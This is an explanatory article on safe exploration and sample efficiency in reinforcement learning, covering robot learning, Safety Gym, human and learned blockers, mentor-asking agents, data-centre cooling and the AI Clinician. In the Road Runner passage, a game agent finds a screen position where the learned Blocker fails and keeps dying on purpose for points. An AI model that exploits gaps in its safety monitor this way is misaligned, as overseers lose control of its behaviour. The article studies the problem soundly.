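A robot that learned in two hours to fit a dashboard panel seems to have used its practice far more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games. The robots worked from camera images and had to deal with friction, bending cables and badly held objects, none of which occur in Go. In some respects they also outperformed the people and imitation policies they had learned from, so they were doing more than copying.

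But people supplied much of what those missing trials would have taught. The clearest evidence is that HIL-SERL failed on all three tasks without demonstrations or corrections, even though the robot and learning algorithm were the same. Luo and colleagues did not continue that test for millions of trials, so it doesn't show how many trials each demonstration replaced. AlphaStar also depended on human games, even though it practiced far more than any robot could.

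Published training times can hide some of this labour. Lei and colleagues describe the roughly 85 hours of practice after the demonstrations as autonomous, but in seven of the eight tasks a person watched and pressed a key to record each success. AutoSERL doesn't need a person to correct the robot, but it still needs one to label successes. Many researchers still use both demonstrations and corrections. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), training on each task begins with 20 demonstrations, and a person corrects the robot as it practises.

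The tasks are also narrow. HIL-SERL's memory-card policy inserts one kind of card into one kind of slot, usually with the card already in the gripper. QT-Opt could pick up objects it had never handled, but only after hundreds of thousands of practice grasps on about 1,000 different objects. The two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but learning to handle variety probably accounts for a large share of those grasps.

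Narrowness may be less of a drawback in a factory, which often needs a robot to do only one thing. At two hours of supervision per task, one person could train 1,000 policies in about a working year. Those policies might cover a lot of assembly work, though they would not enable a robot to handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

The memory card task also has a natural limit that Go lacks. Once the robot reliably inserts the card, more practice can only make it faster. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so each improvement gave it a stronger opponent, and it kept improving well beyond the level of any human demonstration. The robot results are therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero could have managed with fewer games. They are much better evidence that a robot doesn't need millions of attempts when a person can demonstrate the task, success is easy to recognise and failed attempts do little harm.

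Supervision also requires that people have time to react. Nobody can correct a whip in mid-stroke, so Luo and colleagues gave the robot 30 demonstrations of the Jenga task and let it practise without corrections. They could do this because a bad stroke only knocked over a tower of wooden blocks.

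## Safe exploration experiments: learning to avoid failures without having them

If a bad stroke of the whip in the Jenga task could blind a bystander, the robot would have to avoid it from the first attempt. Research on *safe exploration* studies how an agent can try unfamiliar actions while keeping the harm during learning within a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents "without actually having to experience them".

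A short argument explains why this is difficult:

1. An agent learns to avoid a failure either by experiencing it or by getting enough information from elsewhere to infer that it would be bad.
2. Some failures are so harmful that the agent may not experience them even once.
3. For those failures, trial and error alone is not enough.

### How far the argument holds

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about model-free agents, which learn from rewards without building a model of the world. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The similar action may be harmless, since a car that skids on ice without crashing may still learn something about crashes. An agent with a good world model might not need even a near miss. Saunders and colleagues compare it to a chemist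 who avoids certain substances even if nobody has ever come into contact with them. But the chemist also relies on prior knowledge, which comes from what other people have learned about chemistry.

An agent can also avoid a failure it knows nothing about by never doing anything new. A water-plant controller that repeats yesterday's dose every day will probably never poison anyone, but it has given up exploration and so won't find a better dose.

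The claim that some failures must never happen, even once, is less obvious. In a simulator, an agent can cause any failure thousands of times, as long as the simulator includes it. Saunders and colleagues reply that people are too hard to simulate accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. But "not even once" is also stricter than the standard people usually apply. Cities allow Waymo's cars to drive even though they still have crashes that injure people. It is more realistic to require that a failure be very unlikely.

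Trial and error does badly even by this weaker standard. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 trials. An agent that doesn't change its behaviour will fail this way three times on average in that many trials, and each failure hurts somebody. One failure may not be enough to learn from, as an experiment with Pong shows below.

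### Safety Gym: learning to stay within a limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds that OpenAI built to measure progress on safe exploration. A robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The robot can be a simple one that slides and turns, a car, or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins are in its way, and the layout changes with every trial.

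The simulator gives the agent a reward r for progress and a separate cost c, which is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

This is *constrained reinforcement learning*. The number d is the highest average cost per trial that the designer will accept. Ray and colleagues set it to 25 for trials of 1,000 steps.

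Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but they would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Nobody can tell which will happen before training starts. A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximises

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d)$$

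where J_r is its average reward per trial, J_c its average cost and λ the current penalty for each unit of cost. Whenever the average cost is above d, the program raises λ. When the cost is below d, it lowers λ again, but never to less than zero.

Suppose a shortcut through a danger zone earns 2 extra points of reward and adds 10 units of cost. The agent will take the shortcut while λ, the penalty per unit of cost, is below 0.2. If this keeps the average cost above the limit of 25, λ rises past 0.2 and the agent learns to go around. The method depends on violations because the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

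Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms across the 18 worlds that contain hazards. The table gives each result as a percentage of ordinary PPO's, which ignores costs. CPO is designed to stay within the limit at every update, and TRPO is a predecessor of PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward | Final policy's cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores costs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
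| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 24% | 3% | 25% |

The Lagrangian agents ended up close to the limit but gave up most of the reward, and with Doggo they earned almost none. Ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk, but the constrained versions struggled to teach it to walk safely.

The last column matters most for safe exploration, and a quarter of PPO's cost is still a lot. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so an agent that kept exactly to the limit on average would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps, or 2.5% of the total. For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, the figure would be 2.5 million. No owner of a real robot would accept this, and the training is acceptable only because violations in a simulator do no damage. Ray and colleagues write that standard model-free methods that keep no store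 of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They expected methods that use memory or a learned model to do better.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. An average of 25 could mean 25 unsafe steps in every trial, or 1,000 in one trial out of forty and none in the rest. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability of a high cost or on the average of the worst outcomes.

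Critics point out that a designer can get the cost function wrong, just as with a reward, so constraints may only move the problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements too. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than goals do, because a rule against hitting people is useful whatever the robot is building. That prediction is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

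*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) recommends counting the cost of the whole training run. It notes that many benchmark comparisons look only at the reward and cost of the final policy, so a method can score perfectly after any number of accidents during training. The difference between these two measures matches the distinction Vandergrift and colleagues draw between solving a simulator and learning in deployment.

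### Trial without Error: a person who blocks the worst actions

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent catastrophes during training as well. Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. After about four and a half hours, the researchers train a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions too, since a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.
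3. The Blocker takes over, the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the Blocker never stops watching.

The agent learns only from mistakes that it attempts but is stopped from making. Deaths in Atari games do no real harm, so the researchers designated certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The researchers chose events that a player can prevent at the last moment. Many real accidents become unavoidable long before they happen, so a person who blocks only the final action would be too late to prevent them.

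In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

### Why a penalty was not enough

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them after the first phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a trial. Even so, these agents never stopped causing catastrophes.

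The researchers investigated this in Pong by counting how often a blocked agent still attempted the forbidden move after it had mastered the game. It did so in about 1.2% of games. To find the cause, they turned off the agent's continued learning and the randomness in its choice of actions, separately and together. Without the randomness, the rate was 7.9%. Without the learning, it was 0.3%, and without either it was zero. So continued learning was the main cause. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops seeing examples of it, and its network gradually forgets how bad it is, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In one agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of the forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%.

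This strengthens the original argument. Even if society tolerated one accident so that a machine could learn from it, the machine might later need another to relearn the lesson, unless its designers kept a record of the first in its training data or stopped it from learning further.

### Road Runner and the price of supervision

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Agents often discover that by dying at the right moment on the first level they can replay part of it, which earns more points than the harder second level. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably included few examples of that position, and it did not block the agent.

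The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. At 0.0001 per frame, there would still be about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames. The agent exploited the Blocker's mistakes without planning to deceive it. It tried many things at random, and training reinforced whatever earned points. Agents can exploit the errors of a learned world model in the same way.

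Saunders and colleagues also estimate how long a person would have to watch:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours of human time.

A safer agent makes this much worse. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, a person would have needed 110 days of continuous watching, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe was falling from a ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year, because agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

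To shorten this, they suggest that the agent could look for catastrophes on purpose while a person is there to block them, or that the person could take a break whenever the agent is far from danger. But a program that decides when the person may leave must never miss a new kind of danger. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) takes up the same idea, describing an agent that learns when to take over from a robot's policy, with a person as a backstop.

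### Staying where return is possible

A person who blocks an agent's actions has to recognise every kind of catastrophe. A simpler rule is to avoid any state from which the agent can't get back. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter can't return to the air by itself.

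They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can get home with a probability of at least δ:

$$P(\text{the agent gets home after a recall}) \ge \delta$$

This probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, so an action can be too risky even when a way back exists. Suppose a robot knows that one of two paths leads out of a valley and the other is a dead end it can't leave, but can't tell which is which. It has only a 50% chance of choosing the right path, so at δ = 0.8 it should stay out of the valley.

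Checking exactly whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a pessimistic estimate of the probability of getting home to be at least δ. Their program rejects some safe plans, but the plans it accepts satisfy the condition if the probabilities it assigns to different terrains are right.

They tested the program on a height map of two square kilometres of Mars, with a simulated rover that can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The rover can measure the heights around it, less accurately the farther away they are. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the map in 15,000 steps.

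| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The explorer without a safety rule learned least, because it soon drove into a crater and couldn't get out. So caution can help exploration as well as limit it when some mistakes are permanent. But among the three cautious explorers, those that accepted more risk learned more. The program makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home, so the 98% applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition.

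The rover can avoid the crater without falling in because it sees the slope from outside. The original argument allows for this kind of information from elsewhere. Such information would not help with a danger that looks like safe ground.

Ray and colleagues consider returnability a flawed definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as squeezing an orange, along with bad ones. It also permits some terrible actions, since a car that hits a pedestrian can often still drive home. The definition works best for a machine working on its own, where the main danger is losing the machine.

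### Why an agent that tries everything ends badly

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a certain kind of agent cannot both explore thoroughly and stay out of trouble. These agents are guaranteed that, in any environment a computer program could describe, their performance will eventually approach the best possible from wherever they are.

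The proof uses imaginary worlds. Suppose an agent has pressed a button five times and nothing good has happened. In some describable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, a sixth press brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never pressed the button again would fail there, so an agent guaranteed to succeed in every world has to press it. The same reasoning then applies to the seventh press and so on, so the agent must keep trying every course of action forever.

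If each press has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k presses is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 presses and less than 1% after 500. In the long run, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer reach any dangerous state has lost most of its abilities. The theorem assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, though they say the result holds for all existing agents of this kind even without that assumption.

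No robot has such a guarantee, and the theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen. Designers can also avoid its conclusion by ruling out worlds in which the sixth press has a miraculous result. The theorem is better read as a warning that "eventually act optimally anywhere" is a less safe goal than it sounds. An agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy it, because nothing it could do from inside the trap would be any better.

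Giving up the guarantee can be sensible. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. An agent that weighs the probabilities tries the second action early. If that action still gives nothing at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying and may miss the larger reward. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never found out and accepted that he might be missing something.

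### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The design is idealised because it assigns a probability to every describable world, which no computer can do exactly.

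They compare letting a person choose the actions with letting a person block them. If the person can recognise every dangerous action as it comes up, blocking is better, because it leaves the agent free the rest of the time. But people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and has never occurred to them, and they might not object if an agent proposed it one step at a time. In that case, letting the person choose the actions is safer than relying on them to block the dangerous ones.

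Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often such an agent has to ask. They score it by its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe and compare this with the mentor's chance:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^{m} - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Here μ_t is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, and μ_t^m is the same probability for the mentor. Because the probabilities multiply across steps, a high average can still leave a low chance of survival. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

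Their first result is negative. An agent that asks for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even when the mentor never would. This is because the world may contain a huge number of kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. If there are more kinds of situation than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

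The agent can do better if two assumptions hold. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough for standard methods to learn. And if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption *local generalisation*. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks for help at random from time to time, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering.

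Under these assumptions, both R_T and the share of steps with a question go to zero as T grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$R_T \lesssim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}, \qquad \text{number of questions} \lesssim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}$$

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For n = 1 and a million steps, the first expression equals 0.01 and the second 100,000, or a question on 10% of steps. For n = 10, they equal about 0.52 and 720,000. An actual agent might do much better than these bounds, but for a robot with a camera the guarantee itself is worth little unless a few numbers can summarise what it sees.

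The result is still encouraging, because the agent never has to experience a catastrophe or observe how close it came to one. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

Earlier work left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible actions and a single attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can. Over time, both the agent's average loss of reward and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help go to zero, without any resets. They think this may be the first formal proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment. Like the earlier result, the proof assumes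 that the mentor is always available and that similar situations call for similar actions.

### Certifying a safe region first

Other methods need no mentor during learning, but someone has to tell them where it is safe to start. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* begins with a few settings that are known to be safe and expands outward. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting x from the results of nearby ones and also estimates its own uncertainty. The program may try x only if even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable:

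$$q(x) - 2\,s(x) \ge h$$

Here q is the predicted result, s its standard deviation and h the lowest safe value. The factor of 2 sets the degree of caution, and other values are possible. Suppose a water plant needs a quality score of at least 5. If a slightly higher dose has a predicted score of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the pessimistic score is 6, so the program may try it. A much higher dose might also have a predicted score of 8 but a standard deviation of 2. Its pessimistic score is 4, so the program can't try it until results from smaller doses have reduced the uncertainty enough.

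*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this test with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return. In a simulation, a rover started on a plain between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. It explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and went around the crater. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target, and a rover exploring at random eventually attempted an unsafe move.

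All this assumes that similar settings have similar results. If a chemical suddenly becomes toxic above a certain dose, the program may predict with high confidence that a higher dose is safe, and try it.

A *shield* is a program that stands between the agent and the world and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker is a learned shield, with no guarantee. Engineers can instead write a shield from a model of the machine and prove that it works, provided the model is right. For example, a drone that flies at speed v and can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

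$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 4 metres per second with braking of 4 metres per second squared, that is 2 metres, so the shield makes the drone brake whenever a wall is 2 metres away. The agent can then explore as wildly as it likes without hitting a wall. But if a worn motor reduces the braking to 3, the drone needs 2.67 metres, and the shield will let it crash.

A shield needs a much simpler model than a full simulator. It only has to be right about what causes harm, and it may exaggerate the danger. Walls suit this well, but Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such rules for complex settings where accidents take many forms. (The next section describes the limits that engineers gave a controller in a working plant.)

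### Guarantees from 2026

Recent work has tried to obtain such guarantees with the large neural networks that modern agents use. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy its method tries during training stays within its limits with a probability of at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the permitted chance of a bad estimate at each one. For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 1 in 100,000. The method makes a cautious estimate of how far the current policy is from each limit and never lets one update use up more than half that distance. It therefore has to start with a policy that is already within the limits, and it needs enough data before every update to make its estimates reliable.

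*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the requirement for a safe start. If the first policy is safe, a bound on violations holds throughout training; otherwise, violations shrink until they reach that bound. The theory also covers the slightly biased estimates that PPO produces, which earlier versions of the method did not allow. Policies trained this way controlled the whole body of a Unitree G1 humanoid and flew a small drone between waypoints without collisions. But both policies learned in simulation and ran on the hardware without further training, so the tests show that the policies transferred successfully but not that a robot can learn safely in the real world.

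Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report tests of safe exploration on physical robots as well as in simulation. Their agent learns several models of the robot that all fit the data so far, and accepts a plan only if it respects the limits in every model. They prove that, under certain conditions on the problem, the agent is safe throughout learning with high probability, and that it finds a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience.

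In the drone example, such an agent might consider braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second squared. It would stay at least 2.67 metres from the wall until it had braked often enough, in open space, to rule out the lowest rate. This would protect it from the worn motor that made the fixed shield fail. But if the true rate were 2, the drone would need 4 metres to stop, and it would hit the wall even though its plan was safe at all three rates it had considered.

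## Data-centre cooling and sepsis treatment: few trials, or none

A drone can test its brakes in open space before it flies near a wall. The cooling plant of a large building has a similar margin for error, since water that is slightly too warm for a quarter of an hour usually only wastes some electricity or makes people less comfortable, but a patient in intensive care has no such margin. Neither cooling nor intensive care has a simulator accurate enough for a program to learn in, so researchers in both fields started from records of decisions that somebody else had made. They could then let a program experiment on the cooling plant, but not on patients.

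The best-documented cooling experiments took place in commercial buildings, although the method grew out of work on Google's data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022; not the HIL-SERL team) describe live tests at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They say their algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in the data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one, but they give no results for the data centres.

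### What the old controller's logs left out

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. Machines called chillers move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside remove it by evaporation. Fixed rules normally determine how many machines run and each one's target temperature. The new program, BCOOLER, controlled 12 of these settings instead. Every five minutes it read 50 sensor values and chose new settings, and its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

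The team had less than a year of logs from the rule-based controller. Experts had written the rules, so the logs recorded sensible decisions, but the controller always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings hardly ever changed. If the controller always sets the cooling-tower water to 75°F, more logs won't show how much energy the system would use at 70°F. A neural network that the team trained on these logs often used only the sensor readings to predict energy use, and its predictions were still accurate because the settings hardly varied.

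Ordinary accuracy tests therefore missed the fault. To find it, Luo and colleagues worked with cooling engineers to identify a few dozen relationships, then checked whether the network had learned them. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when the building needs little cooling but saves energy when it needs a lot. The team then limited the inputs for each prediction to those that mattered for it. This helped, though it sometimes made the network less accurate on the logs.

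The network still had not learned how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, and these pumps use a lot of power. To fix this, the team discarded the old controller's logs and trained only on data from when BCOOLER was in control, although there was about a tenth as much of it.

### Choosing a setting every five minutes

BCOOLER uses ten neural networks, which differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the data. Each predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that have to stay within limits, such as the highest water temperature. Another 59 limits apply to the settings themselves. The program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect those 59 limits, and keeps a combination only if, for each of the 24 predicted quantities,

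$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$$

where μ_c is the average of the ten predictions, σ_c their standard deviation and u the limit. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of pessimistic test.

BCOOLER usually takes the remaining combination with the lowest μ_E + σ_E, where μ_E is the predicted power and σ_E is again the disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions it explores, choosing at random with a preference for a low μ_E − σ_E. Suppose one combination has a predicted power of 500 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 10, and another has 505 with a standard deviation of 40. BCOOLER normally picks the first, because 510 is less than 545. When it explores, it favours the second, because 465 is less than 490. The second might turn out to be much better, and trying it for five minutes uses little extra energy.

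BCOOLER could guarantee that it met the 59 limits on settings, but its compliance with the other 24 was only as reliable as its predictions, and the building's managers tolerated small violations. The old controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permissible combination of settings, and staff could also hand control back to it at any time. An operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand.

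Writing down the limits was hard, because the managers had never needed to list them. Some limits conflicted with each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out settings that the old controller used routinely, so the team relaxed those limits. A hand-written rule set the number of chillers to run. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so learning to choose the number would have required much longer forecasts.

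### Three months with one plant

Each test lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the old controller running on alternate days. At one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, BCOOLER made at most about 13,000 decisions in its half of the 90 days, and only about 650 of them were exploratory. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 decisions, so BCOOLER made fewer decisions in three months than OpenAI Five made in one game.

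BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy at the university and 13% at the mixed-use complex. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the two hours after each change of controller. They had also tuned the old rules beforehand, so savings at a typical plant might be larger. But neither test covered a whole year, and savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the plant was near capacity. The savings grew over time, which may reflect learning, cooler autumn weather or the team's software fixes during the tests.

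One of BCOOLER's improvements was to run the cooling towers harder. This used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers, because the water reaching them was colder. The old rules had kept the water temperature fixed.

BCOOLER could learn from so little practice partly because it looked only 15 minutes ahead, so the result of each decision arrived almost at once. In Dota 2, the result of a decision may take half an hour to appear. Engineers also supplied a great deal, including the limits, the choice of inputs and the rule for the chillers. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of these helped, because that required running two versions of the program side by side for long periods, and they had only one plant at each site.

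*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, still relies on these two tests as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. When it leads to septic shock, more than 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors give intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about the right balance, but a program that tried random doses to find it would kill people.

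In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a program that learned doses entirely from hospital records. They built it as follows:

1. Take the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and divide each into four-hour steps, with 48 measurements per step.
2. Group similar steps into 750 patient states.
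3. Divide fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, including none, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. In 80% of the records, count how often patients in each state who received each action moved to each other state. Leave out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and calculate the policy with the highest expected return.

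The sepsis records cover roughly 240,000 dosing decisions, about nine times as many as in a three-month test of data-centre cooling. But each patient provides only one outcome, which may come months later, and no doctor chose a dose to test its effect.

The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate on the remaining 20% of the records. They then tested it on 79,073 stays at other hospitals. They estimated the program's policy at 84.5 and the doctors' decisions at 56.9 on the scale from −100 to +100. The program recommended less fluid on average and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17%. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the program had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. These were all estimates, because no patient had received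 treatment on the program's advice.

### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Estimating how well a new policy would do from records of someone else's decisions is called *off-policy evaluation*. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate as

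$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here N is the number of patients and R_n is the outcome for patient n. π_e is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action a_t in state s_t, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would.

If the new policy would choose a recorded dose twice as often as the doctors do, such decisions would be twice as common under the new policy, so it is right to count them double. But the weights for each patient's decisions are multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each of 20 recorded actions, that one record gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, so a single survivor with this weight would add about 27,000 to an estimate that has to lie between −100 and +100.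 Such errors would cancel out over endless sets of patients, but a hospital has only one set. In their tests, the unweighted estimates were too large by many orders of magnitude.

A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias, and a few patients still largely determine the result. If one patient has a weight of a million and the other 3,854 each have a weight of 1, that one patient accounts for more than 99% of the total weight.

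Most records get zero weight, because a policy that always recommends one particular dose rules out every patient whose doctor departed from it even once. Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of the 3,855 patients counted. Their stays were unusually short, at 3.7 steps instead of the typical 13, because a doctor has fewer chances to depart from the policy in a short stay. Even when the policy always chose what doctors most often did in each state, only 167 patients counted.

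Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling and softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it chose its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every record then gets some weight, but records in which clinicians departed from the recommended action get little. If the other 24 actions share the 1% equally, a single disagreement makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than it would have been with agreement.

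The estimate of 84.5 looks doubtful for another reason. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula that connects a policy's value V to the share of patients who die, m:

$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}(1 - 2m)$$

T is the number of steps in a stay and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.99 for the AI Clinician. For stays of up to 14 steps, about the average in the Boston records, a value of 84.5 means that between 1% and 8% of patients die. In the test hospitals, 16% died. For the estimate to be right, better doses of two treatments would have to prevent at least half of these deaths. The estimate is much more likely to be too high.

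### Why never treating anyone can score well

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. One of the weighted estimators gave it a higher score than any other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients whose care matched this policy throughout were those who never needed either treatment, and most of them survived. Three members of the AI Clinician team, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper.

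Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same effect when they tried to reproduce the system. The AI Clinician team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that this bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They added that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These are fair points about the AI Clinician's policy, but a good score from a method that can rank untreated sepsis above medical care is weak evidence for any policy.

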